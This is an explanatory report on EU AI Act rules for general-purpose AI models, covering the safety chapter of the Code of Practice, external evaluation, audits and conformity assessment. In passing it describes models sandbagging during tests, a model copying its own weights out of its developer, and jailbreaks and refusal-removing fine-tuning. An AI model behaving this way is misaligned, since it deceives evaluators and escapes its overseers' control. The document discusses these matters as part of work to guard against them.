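Providers of open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

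The European Commission considers a model open-source only if anyone can obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying. A licence fails this test if it allows only research, or if it requires companies to buy a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. A provider also loses the exemptions if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. It may still sell optional support and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights.

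The Commission's one-third guide for companies that modify someone else's model sets a high limit. For the 20-billion-parameter model in the table, a third of the training computation is 8×10²² operations. If the CV firm trained that model further on 100 million tokens of old applications, it would use 6 × 20 billion × 100 million = 1.2×10¹⁹ operations, nearly 7,000 times below the limit. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, so a developer that keeps its figures secret leaves its customers with a stricter limit. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, whereas the true limit for the 400-billion-parameter model would be 1.2×10²⁵.

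A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model becomes when someone removes its trained refusals, which often takes only a small amount of further training. The guidelines refer to a significant change in systemic risk, so the Commission could perhaps treat that person as a provider despite the small amount of training. In practice, most of the responsibility stays with the original developer, who has to anticipate the attack.

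A company can also become the provider of a model it did not build or change. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, but another company builds it into a product sold there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

### What all providers must do, and what the largest must add

Article 53 mostly requires developers to provide information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the technical documentation has to cover, including the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office can ask for this documentation. Developers must also give companies that build on the model a separate set of documents explaining its intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how to integrate it. The CV firm could learn from these documents what kind of data the developer used, but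 probably not how the model treats career breaks.

The copyright policy must include a way to detect and respect opt-outs by rights holders. The public summary of training content must follow a Commission template. Article 53 does not require a provider to make its model safer. The developer of the 20-billion-parameter model must document the tests it ran, but no article on general-purpose models requires it to reduce a danger it finds in those tests.

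That obligation begins with systemic risk. Under Article 55, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay
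- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

These duties are broad enough that two companies could claim to meet them while doing very different things. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice, which turn the duties into specific steps. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. That month, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

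### The safety process in the code of practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wrote the chapter. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would follow the commitments in roughly this order.

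The developer first writes a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess its models and decide whether their risks are acceptable. The framework must state when the developer will run extra tests during development, and when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it already has. The developer must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and must review the framework at least once a year after release.

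**Identifying risks.** Every provider must examine four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps people carry out attacks or cause accidents with such materials
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale
- harmful manipulation: the model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

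The developer must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, past incidents and information from the AI Office. For each risk, it considers whether the danger is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. It also considers how quickly the harm could occur and whether it could be reversed. The developer then writes scenarios describing how each remaining risk could lead to harm.

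**Evaluations and risk modelling.** The developer tests the model for each risk and combines the results with outside information, such as expert interviews and incident records. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, and they must be at least as skilled at this as the people likely to misuse it. Otherwise a model could seem harmless only because nobody gave it the right tools or enough time. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In most cases, independent external evaluators must also test the model.

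Risk modelling traces the steps from capability to harm. If a model can write malicious code, for example, the developer also has to consider who would want it, what else they would need and how well defenders could respond. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

For each specified risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. In a hypothetical example for cyber offence, a model reaches the first tier when it can find known flaws in small programs, the second when it can break into a lightly defended test network without help, and the third when it can do the same to a well-defended one. The developer must justify in its framework which tiers it accepts and with what safeguards.

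The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the model fails all 50 attempts to break into the well-defended network, its true success rate could still be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the model again.

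**Safety and security mitigations.** Possible safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse and giving access only to vetted customers at first. They must withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the safeguards) and further training that removes refusals. The developer also has to consider how it releases the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor requests or withdraw downloaded copies, so it has to rely on safeguards inside the model.

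Security measures protect the weights until the developer publishes or deletes them. They must be able to stop attackers at least as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. They must also cover insiders. Samwald and colleagues count AI models as possible insiders because a model might copy its own weights out of the company. A developer is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model.

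By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer be true. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and describes what the developer plans to do with the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits a shorter one on time. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months.

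A separate commitment covers who does this work inside the company. The executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development, but a head of research may be responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and gives companies a checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

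**Serious incidents.** The deadline for a first report depends on what the model directly or indirectly led to.

| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

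The period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Developers may have trouble finding out about incidents, because the people harmed usually deal with the maker of an app and may not know whose model it uses. Samwald and colleagues therefore require developers to search police and media reports and to tell other companies and users how to contact them.

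### Would the risk of deepfakes enter this process?

The chapter does not apply to many image and video generators, because it covers only models with systemic risk. The image generator in the Commission's example took about a hundredth of the computation in the upper threshold. The European Commission also places a model that can only fill in missing parts of pictures outside the definition of a general-purpose model, although "nudification" apps can use the same technique to replace clothing with a naked body. The Act addresses the danger from these tools through its rules on systems, including the ban in Article 5.

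The process would apply to a large chatbot model that also produces images, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, or to an image model that the Commission designated. Fake videos of politicians could fall under harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks, if someone used them to mislead voters on a large scale. Sexual deepfakes are not among the four, but Samwald and colleagues name child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples that providers must draw on when they list other risks, so a provider has to consider them.

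The provider could still drop them at the next stage by arguing that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, since small, freely available models can already make convincing sexual deepfakes. The AI Office could reply that a popular chatbot gives this ability to millions of people who would never install such a model. But the chapter treats reach as only a contributing characteristic of systemic risk and the link to advanced capabilities as essential, so the provider has the better argument on the wording alone.

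The Commission may take a broader view. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a news agency report on the Commission's announcement, lists threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. A provider that does not identify sexual deepfakes as a risk must still describe in its model report how it identified risks, and the AI Office can question the omission. The provider might also have to report individual cases within 15 days if its model led to serious harm to a victim's mental health.

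### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in August 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter may not apply to them yet.

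Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The marketing news site PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

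A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. It must explain to the AI Office what measures it uses instead of the code's and why they are adequate. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with each of those in the code. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The code therefore influences even companies that rejected it, and *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that it informs the Commission's assessment of their alternatives.

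Signing the code gives less legal certainty than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments and may reduce a fine because of those commitments. But the code gives no presumption of conformity, and it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The code's text seems not to have changed in 2026, but its legal basis did. Under Article 56(6), as amended in July, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Previously, the AI Office and the Board made this assessment. The article also no longer includes the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which had been one way to make the code's measures apply to companies like Meta.

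### Is computation a good guide to danger?

Critics of the thresholds point out that the amount of computation used in training does not directly measure danger, and that the link between the two is weakening. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 3.6×10²⁵ operations would take 1.2×10²⁵ after one year and 4×10²⁴ after two, which is below the threshold.

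Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, has a similar effect. The European Commission does not count the computation used to train the large model. If a developer trains a 60-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.3×10²⁴ operations. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of those tokens and the developer does not publish them, that adds about 0.8×10²⁴. The total is 5.1×10²⁴, about half the threshold, even though the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem can also make it more capable without adding to the training total.

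The threshold can also include too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Many of those models would be well behind the most advanced ones.

The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" but defends its use on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when no benchmark results exist, and an official can check it against the number of chips and the training time. Passing the 10²⁵ threshold also creates only a presumption, which the provider of an unremarkable model can contest, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

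These corrections do not work equally well. Companies have a strong incentive to contest their status when a harmless model is above the threshold, but little reason to draw attention to a dangerous model below it, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to discover the danger. Raising the threshold would spare some companies paperwork, but it would also increase the number of models the Commission has to find itself. Adding capability tests would be better than only changing the threshold, and Article 51 allows the Commission to do this without a new law.

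The Commission has been slow to do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that put a review of the computation threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The July amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55. As of early December, the Commission seems not to have changed the threshold or revised its 2025 guidelines.

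Changing the threshold would not fix a problem in the definition. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models at the time, and the European Commission expects that level to rise. A model that can help a beginner attack a power grid will still be able to do so in three years, when it may no longer be among the most advanced. Its provider could then argue that it no longer belongs in the class. Older models may well add less risk once stronger ones are available and defenders have adapted, but this depends on the danger. Software companies can fix a weakness within weeks, but people cannot protect themselves as quickly against a new disease.

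### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Under the code, developers set their own limits and must justify them. In the invented cyber tiers, the developer has to decide what "can break in" means. If the model succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts against the well-defended network, the developer might judge that a 4% success rate is too low for the third tier. But an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at that rate has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer chooses whether its tier uses the success rate per attempt or the chance of success over many attempts.

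Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes this objection more generally. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and she argues that nobody holds them accountable for these decisions or requires them to disclose that they are decisions. GovAI finds a similar problem with biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so outsiders cannot easily compare their results. A developer also loses revenue every week it delays a release, which gives it a reason to choose lenient limits.

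Part of the reply is that experts have no agreed figure for how much a model may help a would-be attacker, and any test legislators had written into the Act in 2024 would probably be out of date by now. By leaving the limits to developers, the EU can learn from several approaches before it settles on one. The code also prevents some obvious abuses. A developer must define its tiers in the framework, and if it later relaxes them, it must record the change and the reason and send the new version to the AI Office.

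This is stricter than the arrangement for the CV firm, which also chooses its own limits but normally keeps its file until an authority asks for it. The AI Office receives the model report automatically. It can then demand more information, test the model itself, and require the provider to reduce the risk or recall the model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

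The reply is persuasive as long as the AI Office has the expertise to challenge a company's reasoning. Even then, an official reading five reports that each define a successful attack differently will struggle to tell which developer is the most lenient. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. In the cyber example, every developer could report its success rates for one attempt and for 50, whatever limit it had chosen. This would add little work, since developers already run these tests, and the AI Office could ask a company with an unusually high limit to explain it.

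## The view that outsiders must check: conformity assessment, external evaluation and audit

If every developer reported test results in the same format, outsiders could compare companies more easily, but they would still have to trust the figures. A developer could truthfully report that its model failed all 50 attempts to break into a test network without mentioning that testers gave each attempt only ten minutes. People who favour independent checking want someone outside the company to see the evidence and repeat at least part of the work.

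### Why outsiders might find more

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that a developer's financial interest in releasing a model puts pressure on its safety teams to narrow their tests or approve the release early. It also warns of groupthink, in which members of a close team stop voicing doubts. An outsider has less to lose by raising a problem, at least if the company does not choose and pay them.

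There is some evidence that outside testers find problems insiders miss. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These developers had agreed to cooperate, so the cases do not show how much testers would find at a company that had something to hide. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

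Publishing more information would only partly help, because developers have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how their filters recognise a dangerous request, and most readers could not interpret many of the others. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with company finances. An auditor who works with several developers could also notice if one uses much weaker tests than the rest.

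Current practice is far from this. Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Assessments were voluntary, usually happened once, and took place under confidential contracts that let developers influence the timing and scope. Most also examined a single model. Even correct results can then mislead, because a company's public chatbot might pass every test while its own engineers use a stronger version with fewer safeguards.

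### The access auditors ask for

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company says, while one at the highest level assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal information | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
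| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; test logs; safety documents; past incidents; interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years | Everything inside every model; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections of buildings and hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

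They recommend the first level for all developers no more than about a year behind the most advanced, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million a year. The third and fourth levels were not feasible when they wrote, but they thought both could become feasible in 2027 if investment started soon.

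The first level offers less assurance than the word "audit" suggests, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Among the first examples, they include a review by the non-profit evaluator METR of a report on sabotage risks by the developer Anthropic. Such a review can catch an obvious mistake, but an auditor who spends three weeks sending questions to a model cannot tell whether the company follows its own safety rules.

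### Self-assessment for most high-risk uses

The Act's conformity assessment is narrower than these audits because it covers only whether one product meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement.

This procedure, internal control, comes from Annex VI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces. For the CV assistant, the software firm would carry out three checks:

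1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the assistant meets the requirements on risk management, data, oversight and so on.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation.

The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that shows compliance with EU product law, and registers the assistant in an EU database. No outsider has to read the file before the first sale. The firm could pay for an independent review, and a large customer might insist on one, but it would not replace the firm's own assessment.

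According to recital 125, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the different risks that these uses involve. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out these assessments.

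### When a notified body must assess the system

The exception is biometrics, which covers identifying people at a distance, categorising them by physical or behavioural traits, and recognising emotions. A provider of such a system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If both are still missing when the Annex III duties start in December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

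Some generative products will fall under this rule. Suppose a company builds an assistant for telephone banking on a model that processes speech, and the assistant tells staff when a customer sounds angry. That is emotion recognition, because it relies on the customer's voice. A similar tool that only read customers' emails would not count, since text is not biometric data. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what the provider of the voice assistant would have to go through:

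1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another.
2. The notified body examines the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it receives full access to the training, validation and testing data.
4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
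5. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can also request access to the model, including its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before it reapplies.
7. After certification, it audits the provider periodically and can run new tests. The provider must also tell it about changes that could affect compliance.

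The declaration in the first step prevents a provider from secretly applying to several assessors and using the best result. If three assessors worked independently and each had a 70% chance of finding a particular fault, there would be a 66% chance that at least one missed it.

The fourth step is probably the biggest difference from internal control. If the CV assistant had needed a notified body, the body could have asked the firm to compare ethnic groups as well as men and women, or to test enough applicants to show that the true gap was below 3 percentage points. Under internal control, the firm alone decides that 1,000 qualified applicants are enough.

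Some of the later steps fit generative AI poorly. The voice assistant's provider may have bought the underlying model from another company, in which case it cannot retrain the model or hand over training data or parameters that it does not have. The notified body's access would then depend on the provider's written agreement with its supplier, which may grant much less than Annex VII assumes.

The provider of a biometric system cannot choose the assessor if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. Under Article 43, as reproduced on activeMind.legal, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. A generative tool that helps police judge whether evidence is reliable is also high-risk, but because it is not biometric, its provider assesses it alone.

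### AI inside regulated products

For medical devices and most other products in Annex I, the manufacturer instead follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. For a chatbot that recommends insulin doses, the notified body that examines the medical device would also examine the chatbot. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but manufacturers of high-risk products can do this only if they also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements.

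Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) compared these procedures with Annex VII in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The four work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of organisations that certify products. They found that several procedures included no audit of the manufacturer's quality management, although quality management is central to both of the Act's own procedures. This is a serious omission for software that may change every month.

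The July 2026 amendments, adopted after Jacobs and colleagues finished their article, largely fix this problem. The amended Article 43(3) requires an assessment of quality management for these products and adds the periodic audits from Annex VII. But AI still becomes high-risk through this route only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and Jacobs and colleagues object that those laws do not consider how AI might make a product more dangerous. For example, software made for a single patient can guide life-or-death treatment decisions without needing an outside assessment, because EU law treats most custom-made medical devices differently from mass-produced ones.

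### What changed in July 2026

The amendments made the AI Office responsible, under Article 75(1e), for assessing certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, namely those that it supervises and for which Article 43 requires an outside assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task from a body that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

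This arrangement should make it harder for a provider to pick a friendly assessor, but it will apply to few products. The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms. Most regulated products are outside its supervision, so most of the systems the arrangement covers are biometric. It would cover the voice assistant if its maker had also trained the model. If the same company sold a tool for ranking job applicants, it would still assess that tool itself.

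Article 75a(7) is broader. It allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor any AI system it supervises, including ones that are not high-risk. An auditor could, for example, test whether a chatbot's safeguards against sexual deepfakes still work after an update. But the Office does not have to appoint anyone, and Article 75a neither sets a schedule for audits nor requires the Office to publish the auditors' findings.

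The third addition is Annex XIV, a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. It includes one code for generative AI, AIH 0301, and another for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A notified body assessing the voice assistant would need both the generative AI code and the one for emotion recognition, AIB 0203. The codes do not extend outside assessment to any additional products.

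### How many notified bodies exist?

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its *Notification* page that a notified body can start work only after a national authority has verified its competence and notified the Commission and the other member states. The Commission must publish a list of these bodies and keep it up to date. The number seems small, but an exact figure for December 2026 is hard to establish. According to Standard Intelligence, a company that sells compliance services, only a few bodies had AI Act designations in early 2026, and several member states had not yet set up the authority that grants them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* had reported similar delays for medical devices.

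Legislators responded by temporarily allowing notified bodies for regulated products to assess AI in those products without a separate AI Act designation, provided that an authority has already checked their independence and competence against certain AI Act criteria. Recital 18 of the amending regulation limits this to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for regulated products begin in August 2028. The measure helps manufacturers that want an early assessment, but the bodies will need full designations by the time most manufacturers need assessments.

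### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

No notified body assesses general-purpose models. For those with systemic risk, outside checks come mainly from the code of practice. A signatory must run its own tests and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, presents this rule as an answer to longstanding concerns about the companies.

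The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule's two exceptions. A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already met the standard. This makes sense for minor updates, though a developer might overlook a new danger that the usual benchmarks do not measure. The developer is also exempt if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of external evaluators in its report to the AI Office.

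Evaluators must receive adequate access. According to the Future of Life Institute, this can include the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working), its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The last matters because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that an attacker might later unlock. On paper, this access exceeds what the first level of Brundage and colleagues' scheme requires. But the evaluators test a model for particular risks, and the code does not require them to check whether the company follows its own safety procedures.

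The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a copy of the safety and security chapter, defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The definition sets no limit on fees. A small evaluation firm that earned half its income from one developer would presumably fail the test, but it is less clear whether a firm that earned 15% would. The code also has no scheme for accrediting evaluators, so the developer initially judges whether they are qualified and independent.

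The first draft named the AI Office itself as a possible tester before release, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported, but the final rule mentions only external evaluators. Their available reports go to the AI Office with the developer's model report, subject to confidentiality. The developer has to publish only a summary of its own report, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

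After release, the code also requires developers to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again with an exception for models similar to a safe one. Developers must not sue these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not accessing or altering users' data. Independent evaluators could find problems that a team chosen by the developer did not look for.

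The Commission can also evaluate a model under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this to judge compliance when the information a provider has supplied is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code.

Such an evaluation differs from an audit mainly in what triggers it. Auditors work to a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and normally give an opinion on everything within their remit. The Commission chooses which model to examine and which question to ask, so it may never evaluate some models. But it has more authority than a private auditor because a provider that refuses access risks a fine.

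### The yearly audit of very large platforms

The EU's clearest example of a regular independent audit comes from another law, the Digital Services Act. Its Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each provider must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the provider has properly assessed the risks its service poses to society and taken measures against them, and whether it has met its other duties under that law.

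The platform must give the auditors access to all relevant data and to its premises, and must answer their questions. The auditors' fee cannot depend on the result. They cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and they cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about their recommendations. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

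These audits matter for generative AI because many people use chatbots inside social networks and search engines. Under recital 32 of the amending regulation, the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into such a service. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, but under the same recital, authorities may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So a confidential finding about a platform's image generator might not reach an AI Act case.

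The auditors check compliance with the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. They might examine whether a social network considered the risk that its chatbot would spread sexual deepfakes, but they would not certify that the chatbot meets the AI Act's requirements. An image app with 200,000 users would have no such audit, even if its safeguards were much worse.

| Who checks | What | When | Access | Who sees the result |
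|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider (Annex VI) | A high-risk system, in most Annex III uses | Before sale and after substantial changes | Whatever it has or its suppliers share | The provider; authorities on request |
| A notified body (Annex VII or product law) | Biometric systems without full use of standards; many regulated products | Before sale, then periodically | Files and data; the model as a last resort | The provider; authorities learn of certificates and refusals |
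| External evaluators (code of practice) | Systemic risks of the most capable models | Before release, with two exceptions | Model internals and versions with few safeguards | The developer and the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| The Commission or its experts (Article 92) | A general-purpose model | When information is lacking or to investigate a systemic risk | Programming interfaces, source code | The Commission |
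| Experts the AI Office appoints (Article 75a) | AI systems under its supervision | When the Office chooses | Access that the Office can order | The Office and national authorities |
| Auditors under the Digital Services Act | A very large platform, including AI built into it | At least yearly | Data, premises and staff | The Commission, the national regulator and, with redactions, the public |

### The limits of auditing

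Few people are qualified to audit an advanced AI developer, and many of them hold shares in one. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but letting other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. Audit firms without such ties may still struggle to stay independent if they rely on a few clients for their fees. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can raise doubts about the auditor's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit and seven to stay within 15%. There may not be enough frontier developers to give even two or three firms that many clients.

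Access also creates risks. Each person who can see a model's weights or the details of its safeguards is another target for bribery or hacking, and an auditor with several clients could carry secrets between them. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers. A more ambitious solution is a secure environment where auditors can test a model but not copy it, and the company cannot see their questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

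Auditors themselves worry that audits can turn into paperwork. A bad audit can be worse than none if it leads a hospital to trust a product that nobody has properly tested. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed after accountants had approved accounts that hid enormous frauds. Brundage and colleagues conclude from these cases that auditors become unreliable when a few large clients provide most of their income. They want a non-profit body, whose standards the government would approve, to inspect auditors and remove the bad ones. Standards for assessors would solve only part of the problem. According to the German technical association VDE, the draft European standard prEN 18285 lists the types of evidence an assessor should collect for each of the Act's requirements. That would make assessments more consistent, but providers would also know exactly which documents to prepare.

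These objections are good reasons to limit how many audits the law requires, but they do not justify the way the Act distributes them. An assistant that detects anger in customers' voices may need a notified body, while one that decides who gets a job interview does not, although its mistakes can do far more harm. Requiring a full outside assessment of every high-risk system would overwhelm the few notified bodies. Random checks would be more realistic. If authorities sent an independent assessor to 5% of self-assessed systems each year, a product on sale for ten years would have a 40% chance of at least one visit. The provider could not choose the assessor or know when to expect a visit.

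## The view that the duties are too costly or too unclear, and the 2026 delay

Random inspections would further burden companies that already find the Act too expensive and too vague. In the strongest version of their complaint, they accept that AI used in hiring or medicine should be safe, but ask how they are supposed to prove it when nobody has settled how much proof is enough.

The maker of the CV assistant could face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly turnover if an authority disagrees with the limits the firm set for itself. A harmonised standard would reduce that risk, but the Commission had not cited any in the Official Journal by August 2026, the original start date for the Annex III duties. The firm could have paid consultants to devise a method, but it might have had to replace it a year later.

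Manufacturers also complain about overlapping laws. A company that makes insulin pumps already needs a quality management system and a risk file under medical device law, and the AI Act requires both for high-risk software inside the pump. The company may use one system and one file for both laws, but its engineers must first work out which requirements are the same and which differ despite using the same words.

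In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause to the AI Act. The next month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November.

### What compliance might cost

The best-known estimate of compliance costs comes from Andrea Renda and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), which the European Commission paid for. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the hours involved and multiplied them by a wage. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that compliance would cost €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. The largest items were robustness and accuracy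 (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). They assumed that the company previously did none of this work. A company without a quality management system would also spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

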